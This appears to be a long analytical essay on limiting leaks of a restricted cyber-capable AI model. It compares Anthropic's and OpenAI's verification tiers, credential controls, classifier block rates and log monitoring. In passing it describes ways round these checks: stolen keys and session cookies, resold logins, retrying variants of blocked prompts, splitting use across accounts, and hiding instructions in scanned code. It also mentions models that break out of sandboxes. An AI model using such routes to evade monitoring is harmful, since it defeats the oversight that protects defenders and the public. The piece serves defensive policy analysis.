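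### How far the argument goes

The leak formula assumes that partners fail independently, but many use the same cloud hosts, sign-in services and open-source tools, so one flaw can expose several of them together. Tom's Hardware traced the Mercor breach to the compromise of one such shared tool, LiteLLM.

Shared causes of failure make a leak less likely in any given year, but a leak then involves more partners. Suppose that half of each partner's 1% risk comes from a single cause that would make all 200 leak together. The chance of at least one leak falls from 86.6% to about 63%. If the entire risk came from that cause, the chance would be only 1%, but all 200 partners would leak in the same year. The expected number of leaking partners is about two a year in every case. However much of the risk is shared, the chance of at least one leak can't fall below the riskiest partner's own chance,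 so it is at least 10% in a group with a partner at 10%.

The formula also ignores the size of a leak. It treats an engineer letting a colleague run one query the same as a criminal selling a working API key to hundreds of customers. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) analyzes events that can happen only once, so that a second failure adds no further damage. The theft of model weights is close to such an event. Glasswing partners have only hosted access, however. Anthropic can close that connection, and a second leak can do further harm. The damage depends heavily on how long the connection stays open.

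The provider can also lower the risk at every partner at once, for example by accepting only hardware keys instead of passwords, or only requests from registered computers. If such measures cut each partner's risk to a tenth, the chance of a leak among 200 partners at 1% each would fall from 86.6% to 18.1%. In the uneven group it would fall from 71.2% to 11.3%, and no one would need to identify the ten weak partners first. This seriously challenges the idea that the least careful partner decides everything, because the provider would be replacing part of that partner's judgment with its own. The gain would be smaller where the main danger is a willing insider, who has both the key and the computer. In the case of outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues warn that AI companies may lack staff with experience of the necessary safeguards, and that those who have it may not have time.

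Finally, the chance of serious harm can be much lower than the chance of a leak. If 200 partners each had a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 86.6%. If one leak in 20 led to serious harm, the yearly chance of serious harm would be 9.5%. If one in 100 did, it would be 2%. The April group said it built simple websites. Lindner thought the leak was inevitable but was unsure how much of the model's supposed danger was real and how much was marketing.

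These fractions are guesses, and a single fraction for all leaks is probably misleading, because leaks that attackers seek out are likely to be more dangerous than accidental ones. Most people who come across a colleague's login have no plan to attack a power company, but someone who spends months looking for the weakest of 200 partners probably has a use for the model in mind.

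## The view that every partner can be held to one security standard

People who favor entry standards agree that the least protected partner matters most, but they think the provider can set a minimum for that partner's security. If a few weak partners account for most of the risk, the provider can refuse to admit them until they meet its requirements. It can also check who is applying and remove any partner that falls short.

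A standard can greatly reduce the risk of a leak without eliminating any partner's risk. In the uneven group from the previous section, ten weak partners with a yearly risk of 10% each raised the chance of at least one leak to 71.2%. If entry requirements cut their risk to 1% each, they would still be ten times as risky as the other partners, but the group's chance of a leak would fall to 25.2%.

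That improvement depends on all ten meeting the standard. If three of them only claimed to meet it and stayed at 10%, the group's chance of a leak would be 43.8%. How well this approach works therefore depends on what the provider asks for and how it knows partners comply.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the merger of Project Glasswing with an older program that gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. All three tiers of the merged program include the Mythos models. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards and in what it asks of applicants.

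| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized mock attacks, exploit development | Authorized mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
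| Controls the applicant attests to | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in; seven-day keys; company-domain accounts; company-controlled devices; outbound network controls; background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

#### What applicants have to show

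Defense Access is for people who protect systems: company security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and independent researchers. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* adds that individual researchers should have a record of reporting vulnerabilities.

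Red Team Access is for people whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission, and the evidence they must provide depends on the kind of applicant. A company with its own attack team has to name the team and its lead, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must show that the team is competent, for example with professional certifications or a redacted test report. It also needs proof of a working security program. This can be a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, both of which involve an outside auditor. It can also be the cybersecurity section of the company's latest annual report, which the company writes itself, or a paid bug bounty program at least a year old.

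Testing firms have a different list of requirements. An established firm needs to meet only one, such as an industry accreditation, full membership in an international forum of incident-response teams, or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. These items are good evidence that a firm is real and can test software, but weak evidence of how well it guards its own logins, because a two-person firm can find an important flaw and still keep an API key in a shared folder.

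An applicant for Specialized Access has to show that it is authorized to test systems such as interbank transfer networks, and list the work it cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access.

#### What the controls are meant to stop

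Each control addresses at least one way access can spread. Multi-factor sign-in requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough. A thief can still phish for the code, which is why the higher tiers require phishing-resistant sign-in. Replacing API keys every seven days limits how long a forgotten or copied key works, but a week is still a long time if the person who finds the key knows what it gives access to.

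Accounts on the company's own domain make it easier to tie each user to an employee and cut off access when they leave. Company-controlled devices make logins harder to share. Outbound network controls limit which outside addresses the computers can contact, so an intruder or a misbehaving AI agent has fewer places to send stolen data and fewer targets to attack. Background checks are the only control on the list aimed mainly at willing insiders. They may reveal a criminal record or a false employment history, but they can't show which employee will give someone in a chat channel access as a favor.

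From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in for Defense Access too, and will stop accepting static or long-lived API keys there. It recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the organization's own identity system and receives a credential that expires quickly, so there is no permanent key for someone to leave in a file.

The user limits are also a control, since a group of 25 has fewer logins to steal than a whole department. The lowest tier has no such limit by default, and a customer on Anthropic's Team plan can't limit access to just its security staff, because approval applies to every user on the plan. A small company's sales staff might therefore get the tier's permissions too.

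These rules do not cover the firms that Anthropic hires, so they would not close the vendor route that outsiders used in April.

### Limits on passing access to others

A security standard for partners achieves little if they can give the model to people who haven't met that standard. By default, approval under Anthropic's program covers only work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent vulnerability research. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs further approval for each service or product it offers.

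Anthropic divides such uses by how directly the client interacts with the model. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and review the finished work before the client receives it. In a constrained product, the client uses software that runs the model in the background. Anthropic accepts applications for constrained products only under Defense Access and only if it can retain the data. In both cases, a named company officer must sign off.

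Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal. The threat of removal probably matters more to a security company that has built a product on the model than to a contractor who is about to change jobs.

### How OpenAI checks its users

OpenAI began its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It started with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organizations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). OpenAI wanted objective criteria that legitimate users of any size could meet, whereas Anthropic had started with a chosen group. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the sensitive capabilities.

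The program is now part of the Daybreak product line and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some models. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for cybersecurity and covers advanced testing. Under OpenAI's current terms, adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but Red is open only to approved organizations, apart from some existing exceptions.

#### Individuals

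An individual must pass a government ID check, further identity checks and a review of other signals, such as the condition of the device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an outside identity company, Persona, runs the process. The ID check ties an account to a person, and a separate sign-in rule keeps other people out of the account.

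That rule became stricter in stages. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) required individual users of the most capable and permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant account protection from 1 June. In August the company extended the requirement to every individual member and specified a physical security key, giving existing members until 1 October to comply.

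The requirements are stricter than many corporate sign-in policies. A passkey (a cryptographic sign-in credential) stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because the secret must be kept on a physical key and be impossible to copy off it. When a member registers a key, OpenAI checks the key's model using signed information from the key. Support staff can't reset the member's password or change the sign-in methods, so an attacker gains little by calling support and pretending to be a locked-out member. A member who removes the key can lose approval and has to verify their identity again.

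Identity checks can fail too. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after it found a technical error in its verification process, and told the users to apply again. It has not said how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to someone who should have failed the check.

#### Organizations

For organizations, Persona verifies the business and OpenAI then reviews whether it is suitable. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires customers in the Red tier to enforce single sign-on in every workspace where they use it. GPT-6 Cyber, the company's strongest cybersecurity model, needs separate approval, and by default programs can reach it only from network addresses the customer has registered. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI released the model to selected Red customers on 5 November and rated it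 "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework.

Daybreak customers may not resell access, build it into a product or pass it to outsiders. A separate program lets partners do client work. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* explains that these partners can use the models in services and products, provided they keep direct access to themselves. Since 20 November, OpenAI's general usage policies have required approval for any intermediary that gives others direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*. That rule covers ordinary models as well as those in Daybreak.

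### Taking the applicant's word for it

The main weakness in both programs is their reliance on attestation, an organization's own statement that it meets a requirement, for much of the security standard. Anthropic checks that an applicant exists and asks for evidence that it does security work, preferably links to public registers that staff can look up independently. But for the security controls, it asks the organization to "attest" that they are in place. Help Net Security wrote that applicants must provide proof of these controls, but Anthropic lists an attestation among the things applicants need, and its longer instructions do not ask them to document each control.

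OpenAI has made a similar distinction between people and organizations. It requires individuals to use a security key and checks the key's make, but in May it let organizations meet the same rule by attesting that their single sign-on used phishing-resistant authentication.

Providers can check some controls themselves. Anthropic can check the age of an API key, for example, and the next section covers how far that kind of enforcement can go. But a provider can't tell from an incoming request whether the employer ran a background check, and it usually can't tell whether the laptop's malware protection works or whether the company's firewall limits outgoing connections. For these controls, the provider has to trust the partner or send someone to inspect them.

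Attestation still has some value. Someone at the partner has to read the list, and may learn from doing so that half the team uses text-message codes. A false statement also gives the provider a clear reason to end access and perhaps to sue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists legal attestations as one of its controls, alongside identity checks and monitoring. But attestation works best on careful organizations, which keep track of their own systems, while a careless one can sign a false statement in good faith.

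### What happened when US defense contractors assessed themselves

The US Defense Department's experience with its contractors is the closest large precedent for holding many independent organizations to one security standard. For years the department took contractors' word that they met its standard, then it decided to send inspectors. The contractors were protecting sensitive documents, however, not access to an AI model.

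From the end of 2017, contractors that held certain sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls, including basic ones such as using multi-factor sign-in and enforcing strong passwords. From late 2020 many contractors also had to report a self-assessment score, on a scale from −203 to 110.

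The defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was really −142. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. This case shows how far a company's own score can be from an outsider's and how long a wrong score can go uncorrected, though a single case does not show how common such errors are.

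The department's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. An early version would have had outsiders certify every contractor it covered. In 2021 the department cut this back, partly to spare small companies the expense, and settled on three levels:

- Level 1 has 15 basic requirements for companies with less sensitive contract information. They assess themselves every year.
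- Level 2 has the full 110 requirements. A minority of companies may assess themselves, but most need an accredited outside assessor every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements against skilled attackers, and government assessors carry out the inspection.

At every level, a senior official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. A company can receive conditional Level 2 status with 88 of the 110 points if none of the remaining gaps concerns the most important requirements, but it must then fix those gaps within 180 days.

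The program rule of October 2024 estimated that about 77,000 companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment. For a small company, it put the cost of the assessment and the yearly affirmations at about $105,000 over three years. That excludes the cost of the controls, because the department reasoned that contractors should already have had them. Self-assessment at Level 1 would cost a small company about $6,000.

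The requirements began to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025, mainly as self-assessment. The rule scheduled wider use of outside Level 2 certification for 10 November 2026, Level 3 for a year later, and full application for November 2028. When the first phase began, several hundred companies held a final Level 2 certificate, around 1% of those expected to need one, and fewer than 100 firms could carry out the assessments.

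It is too early to say whether CMMC reduces breaches, and a later section considers whether outside ratings predict them. CMMC assessments cost about $105,000 each, which gives some idea of what inspection would cost. Assessing 200 Glasswing partners at that price would cost $21 million, roughly a fifth of the usage credits Anthropic committed to Glasswing. A company of Anthropic's size could afford that. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations and people to need such capabilities eventually, and inspecting 200,000 organizations at the same price would cost $21 billion.

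Time is probably the harder problem. The Defense Department took about six years after announcing CMMC to put it in contracts, while Anthropic expected competitors to catch up with Mythos within a year. A provider can't build a new inspection system in that time, but it could make more use of audits that partners already have. Anthropic could require an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report from every organization in the two higher tiers, though that would exclude some that it now admits. An auditor would still see only the conditions during the audit, so the report would not include a contractor who lends out access a month later.

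### Who a strict standard leaves out

A bank can meet most of these requirements with systems it already has. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no company domain, no managed laptop and nobody to run a background check. A town's water utility may have one technician for all its computers. Both may need help finding flaws more than the bank does, since the bank can pay for other help.

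Anthropic responded by making the lowest tier easy to enter. *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, NexPanama's Spanish version of the October announcement, reports that Anthropic named regional hospitals and municipal utilities as examples of operators that can qualify regardless of size. Anthropic aims to decide on their applications within two days, which leaves little time to examine an applicant's security. The tier admits the kind of organization that a strict standard would exclude because it is more likely to leak.

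OpenAI is trying to bring weaker organizations up to the standard with money. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for essential services. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reports that OpenAI offered credits and technical help to utilities and states after a series of attacks on water systems. Training could reduce the risk at the weakest partners, where a reduction matters most according to the earlier arithmetic. Subsidized access alone would add holders without making any of them safer.

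The providers mainly reply that partners who undergo less checking get fewer permissions. A thief could do less with a stolen Defense Access login than with a Specialized one, because Anthropic's safeguards still block much of the offensive work. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its newest flagship models for Blue users and reserves its specialized cyber models for Red. In their own tests, both companies found large differences between tiers in how much advanced work the models would do.

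This is a good reason to have tiers, but whether it is enough depends on each tier's size, its leak risk and the harm each leak does. Suppose that 100 Specialized organizations each had a leak risk of 0.2% a year and that 10,000 Defense holders each had a risk of 2%. The Specialized tier would average one leak every five years, and the lower Defense tier 200 a year. For the Defense tier to add less harm overall, its average leak would have to do less than a thousandth of the harm of a Specialized one. These figures are invented, and neither company has published real ones. They show that a lower tier needs very effective safeguards if it is to grow much larger than the one above it.

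Blue's safeguards make a leaked login less dangerous, but they also make Blue less useful to legitimate users. Some security researchers complain that these limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use openly available models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If they are right, the providers will face pressure to loosen the limits on Blue, the tier they check least.

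Anthropic has also made a large exception to the link between checking and permissions. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing members moving to Specialized Access need no new approval for the models they already use. The June newcomers had at least met Anthropic's earlier security requirements, but an organization applying for the same tier today must also show why the Red Team tier is not enough for its work.

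Small projects can also benefit from the model without holding it. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models and started a program that sends engineers to help infrastructure operators. A maintainer can receive a list of flaws without a login to the model, so the scan doesn't give anyone else access. The maintainer still has to find time to fix the flaws and keep the list private until they are fixed.

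## The view that the provider must enforce the controls itself

Proponents of a third view of containment assume that organizations with a login will keep making mistakes. A provider that cannot prevent a mistake can still reduce what an outsider gains from it. For example, an engineer who pastes a credential into a public file does little harm if the credential has already expired.

The provider can enforce the controls itself because partners have only hosted access. A rule in the server software applies equally to a global bank and a two-person charity, and neither has to attest to compliance. It can also cover people whom partner standards miss, such as the vendor's contractor whose access outsiders used in April. If such rules cut each partner's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, the yearly chance of at least one leak among 200 partners would fall from 86.6% to 18.1%, as calculated earlier.

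However, the provider's own errors then matter more. If its permission check also had a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the total risk would be 22.2% instead of 18.1%, and a single failure of that check could expose the model through every partner at once.

### Why a copied API key works for anyone

A developer at a partner organization creates an API key in the provider's console and stores it where a program can read it. The program sends the key with each request, and the server uses it to find the partner's account and then answers. The key doesn't show who sent the request or from which computer, so unless the provider checks something else, a thief's request looks the same as the partner's.

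OpenAI's network-address rule for GPT-6 Cyber is one such check, and a key copied to a thief's own computer would fail it.

Anthropic lists accidental exposure in public code and third-party tools among the most frequent causes of leaked keys. GitHub, a code-sharing site, searches public repositories for Anthropic keys and forwards any it finds to Anthropic, which revokes them and notifies the owners (GitHub, 2024). This search doesn't detect keys in chat messages or on stolen laptops.

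### How workload identity federation replaces the key

Workload identity federation removes the need for a stored key. A workload is a program that runs without a person signing in, such as a nightly scan of a company's code. Many organizations already have a system that verifies each program's identity, and federation lets the provider rely on it. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced the feature's general release on 17 June.

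An administrator at the partner first registers the identity system with Anthropic. The administrator then creates a service account, which is a named identity for a program, and writes a rule stating which programs may use it. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes what happens when a program needs the model:

1. The partner's identity system issues the program a signed token, a short digital statement that identifies the program and the system that issued it.
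2. The program sends this token to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the identity system's public keys and checks that the program's details satisfy the rule.
4. Anthropic returns its own access token, which works for one service account in one workspace (a separate area of the partner's account with its own members and permissions).
5. The program sends the access token with each request and repeats the exchange before it expires.

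The partner can set the access token to last between 60 seconds and 24 hours. The default is one hour, and Anthropic's guided setup suggests ten minutes. Anthropic also logs each exchange and request under the service account's name. If five programs share a key instead, an investigator may be unable to tell which one made a request.

### What a thief gets

| What the thief copies | How long it works |
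|---|---|
| An API key with no expiry date | Until someone deletes it |
| A seven-day API key | Up to 168 hours |
| An access token with the default lifetime | Up to one hour |
| An access token with the lifetime suggested in the guided setup | Up to ten minutes |
| An unused identity token | By default, one exchange for an access token |

Short token lifetimes help most with forgotten copies, such as a credential in an old script or screenshot that someone finds months later. They help less against a thief who is waiting for a token, who could send many requests in an hour and keep any exploits obtained. Until it expires, an access token by default allows everything that an API key for the same workspace would.

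The one-exchange limit can reveal that an identity token was stolen. If the thief uses the token first, the partner's own program fails when it presents the token, and the failure appears in the partner's authentication history. However, most of these failures come from programs retrying after an error, so an administrator may ignore a real warning. Partners can also turn the limit off.

Old API keys can undo much of the benefit of federation because they continue to work alongside it. If a program has both, Anthropic's client software uses the key. A partner that sets up federation but never deletes its keys has added a safer way to reach the model without closing the old one. This is a strong reason for a provider to ban keys instead of just offering an alternative.

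### When an attacker controls the partner's systems

Anthropic warns that federation is "only as strong as the upstream identity provider", meaning the partner's identity system. Someone who takes over that system can issue tokens that Anthropic will accept for any program the rules cover. An intruder on the computer where the program runs may not need to take over the identity system, because they can request a new token whenever the old one expires.

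Careless rules are a smaller version of this problem. A rule can accept every program whose name starts with a given prefix, so a rule meant for one scanner might admit many other programs. The partner's own administrator writes these rules, so federation still depends partly on the partner's habits.

People who sign in through a browser face a different risk. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reported in late August that malware had compromised users' login sessions. The malware copied session cookies, the tokens that keep a user signed in from page to page. A thief who loads a copied cookie can continue the victim's session without being asked for a password or second factor. A hardware security key would not stop this either, because it protects only the sign-in.

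Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded charges, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*. It could not remove the malware from customers' computers, so a user who signed in again on an infected machine would give the attacker a new cookie. The malware was not built to target Claude, and the reports describe attackers using up victims' usage limits, not reaching restricted models. But Engadget describes services that pool stolen AI logins and resell access cheaply. If a partner's Mythos session were resold this way, the buyer could use the model without having attacked the partner.

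### Rules that the software applies

On most of Anthropic's products, an administrator has to assign the extra permissions after approval. In the Claude Console, where customers manage their programs' access, the administrator has to assign them to a particular workspace and add only the people who need them. Anthropic does not allow the default workspace to have them. Every service account automatically belongs to that workspace, so programs across the company would otherwise get the permissions too. On Enterprise plans, the administrator assigns the permissions to a role instead of a workspace.

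The Console keeps a workspace inactive until the workspace meets its tier's requirements. In the two higher tiers, the Console also counts approved users. If an organization exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose the permissions until it is back within the limit. For example, if a Specialized Access organization adds a 26th user, the other 25 lose the permissions.

This penalty is harsh and could interrupt urgent work over a clerical mistake. But it makes the partner correct the problem immediately, whereas a false attestation can go unnoticed for years. A limit on accounts still can't detect two colleagues sharing one login.

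The Console also enforces rules on API keys. In Defense Access workspaces, it allows only keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will allow no API keys in those workspaces, so programs will have to connect another way, such as through federation.

Anthropic gives two different rules on API keys for the higher tiers on the same help page and does not explain the difference. In the section for applicants, it asks Red Team and Specialized organizations to attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days. In the section on setting up the Console, it says both tiers need API keys turned off. If the second rule describes what the Console enforces, these customers cannot use keys there, and the seven-day rule may apply only on other platforms.

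Anthropic includes new models in every tier of the program as it releases them, so a login stolen today might give access to a stronger model next month. The April incident suggests why this is risky, since the group reportedly reached several unreleased models through one contractor's permission. Opening each new model to each workspace separately would be safer, but it would give administrators more work and delay defenders.

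### Safeguards that stay on for approved users

An intruder who gets past every sign-in check still faces the safeguards on the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. It relaxes the classifiers by tier but prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Help Net Security reports that Red Team users still face real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems. Approval for cybersecurity work does not affect the safeguards on biology.

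Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

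ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards and 68% of the time in the Red Team tier, so that tier's safeguards did not lower its success rate on this test.

Anthropic took the results as grounds for confidence that it can share these capabilities safely. The results also show roughly how much capability a thief would gain from a stolen account. A Defense login would give the thief a model that completes 8% of attempts, less than an eighth of the Red Team rate, while a Red Team login would give essentially the full capability that the test measures.

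A thief can keep trying, though, and if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts at the same task are not independent, and some tasks may fail every time. Most attempts would also trigger a block, and a series of blocks on one account gives the provider a reason to investigate.

The difference between tiers looks less reassuring when the lower tier is much larger. In the previous section's invented example, the Defense tier was safer than the Specialized tier only if its average leak did less than a thousandth as much harm. On CyScenarioBench, the less restricted model succeeded only 8.5 times as often as the more restricted one. Success rates don't measure harm, but an 8.5-fold difference in harm would be far too small to make the Defense tier safer in that example.

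The test is also small, and all four Defense successes could have come from a single challenge. The test used Opus 5.5, and a Mythos account may be more useful. When Anthropic tested its models on rediscovering 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

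Safeguards that hinder a thief using a stolen account can also hinder its owner. Anthropic warns approved users that it may still block work their tier allows. A team that is blocked often has a reason to apply for a higher tier, where its login would be more useful to a thief. More precise filters would reduce this pressure and let more engineers do their work with the public model, without a special login. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and considers the safeguards equally robust.

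### Products that return results without exposing the model

A provider can also give customers the model's findings without letting them prompt it. Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for finding flaws in code, has used Mythos 5 since August. Enterprise customers can now use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security even if they are outside the verification program.

The customer chooses a code repository, and the model scans it in the background. Anthropic returns each finding with the type of weakness, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. If a developer works on a fix interactively, the tool uses the models the organization already has, so running a scan doesn't give anyone wider access to Mythos.

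Someone who steals such an account cannot simply ask Mythos to write an exploit, but they might still be able to read the findings, which list unfixed vulnerabilities in the victim's software. They might also scan other people's code. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns, but ownership is hard to verify when anyone can copy a public repository. They could also try hiding instructions to the model in the code. For products that run Mythos in the background, Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended scope, but its August announcement does not describe them.

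These products suit customers who need a list of flaws and fixes. They are less useful to a professional tester, who has to direct the model through a mock attack and respond to what it finds.

### What retained data costs

A provider cannot detect some misuse from a single request. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that requests made with a stolen credential look ordinary one at a time. An attacker can also send hundreds of slight variations of a blocked prompt, hoping that one gets through, or spread an operation over several accounts. To find such patterns, the provider has to keep requests and compare them.

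On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring organizations that use Mythos-class models to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Some of these customers previously had zero data retention, under which Anthropic stored neither. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

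These precautions reduce but do not eliminate the danger of keeping the data. Partners' conversations with Mythos may contain source code, details of unpatched flaws and working exploits. An intruder who stole those conversations might not need access to the model.

Retention also deterred customers. Banks and other regulated companies told Anthropic that if another outside company held their data, they would have to notify their own customers and change contracts. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic had expected the policy to be unpopular and acknowledged that it posed real risks to the business. OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. If strict monitoring drives defenders to a competitor that keeps less data, it covers a smaller share of the total use of such models.

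#### Logs that stay with the customer

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September and began releasing in an early version in late November. The customer still keeps 30 days of prompts and answers, but in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't see the data.

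Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents this as a way to combine privacy with the detection of misuse. The approach removes the central store that would attract thieves and should make monitoring acceptable to more partners. But it makes the partner responsible for responding to alerts. A large bank can assign trained staff to read them. At a careless partner, an alert about a stolen credential may sit unread in a shared mailbox, and an alert about an employee misusing the model may go to that same employee. Anthropic would know that something had happened, but would have to decide without seeing the evidence whether to cut off the customer.

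Until the new system is widely available, approved organizations with an exemption from data retention can use the verification program's models for internal work with zero retention. Anthropic can still block individual requests from these customers, but it has no stored history to search for patterns.

#### Cloud hosts

Monitoring is harder when customers use the model through another company's cloud. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the host, not Anthropic, stores the retained data. On Google's platform, a customer in the verification program must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses.

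The program requires human review of automated alerts by default, but Amazon Bedrock does not yet support it. Anthropic therefore limits the program on Bedrock to organizations with an exemption from data retention, whose conversations it has agreed not to keep. The exemption may go to organizations that Anthropic has good reason to trust, but it leaves the provider with less to examine if one of their accounts is stolen. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced on 30 November that US public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 through Bedrock in Amazon's government cloud, so government defenders now depend on that host too.

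### Approved users who misuse the model

No sign-in system can stop a person who has the right credential, works on the right computer and has decided to misuse the model. Federation confirms which program sent a request, and a hardware key makes it likely that its rightful owner signed in, but neither shows what that person intends to do with the answer.

The threat can also come from outside the organization. In an October version of its program rules, Anthropic said it considers whether someone could compel an applicant to provide access, and whether the applicant might pass capabilities on to others. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Software can't make these judgments about an applicant at the moment of a request.

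Safeguards on the model limit what a disloyal Defense user can do, but they do much less against a disloyal professional tester, whose approved work includes writing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission. The same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on whether the network's owner has agreed to it, and the provider usually can't see the contract. In the Red Team tier, where Opus 5.5 met no blocks in 50 attempts, the provider would probably learn of an attack only by noticing a suspicious pattern across many requests or by hearing from the victim.

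## The view that restriction only buys time

None of these controls stops every approved user who decides to misuse the model, and even perfect controls would not stop another company from training a similar one. Some people therefore judge a restricted release by how much defenders repair before attackers get the same capability. On this view, a leak after eight months may do little damage if defenders finished the important repairs in the first seven.

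Anthropic itself made this case in its April launch announcement. It wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and called Project Glasswing an urgent attempt to use them for defense. Newton Cheng, who leads cybersecurity work on the company's red team, told The Verge that the model should ideally give defenders a "head start" (story reposted by techyes as *Anthropic project glasswing cybersecurity*, 2026).

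### What a head start is worth

The gain from restricting access depends on how long attackers lack a comparable model and how quickly defenders repair flaws in that time. Suppose partners find 10,000 flaws in the first week and repair 500 a month. After six months they have repaired 3,000, and an attacker who then gets the model can still look for the other 7,000. Containing the model for a full year would double the number of repairs, but so would repairing twice as fast for six months. If partners repair only 50 flaws a month, even a year of perfect containment leaves 9,400 open.

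Finding a flaw doesn't help defenders until someone repairs it, and it may hurt them, because an intruder could steal the record of the flaw. After a patch is published, users still have to install it, and attackers can study it to learn how to break into machines that don't have it. Some repairs also add nothing to the head start, because attackers would never have found or used those flaws.

### How long the lead lasted

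On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many competitors would catch up within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. At least one competitor caught up much sooner.

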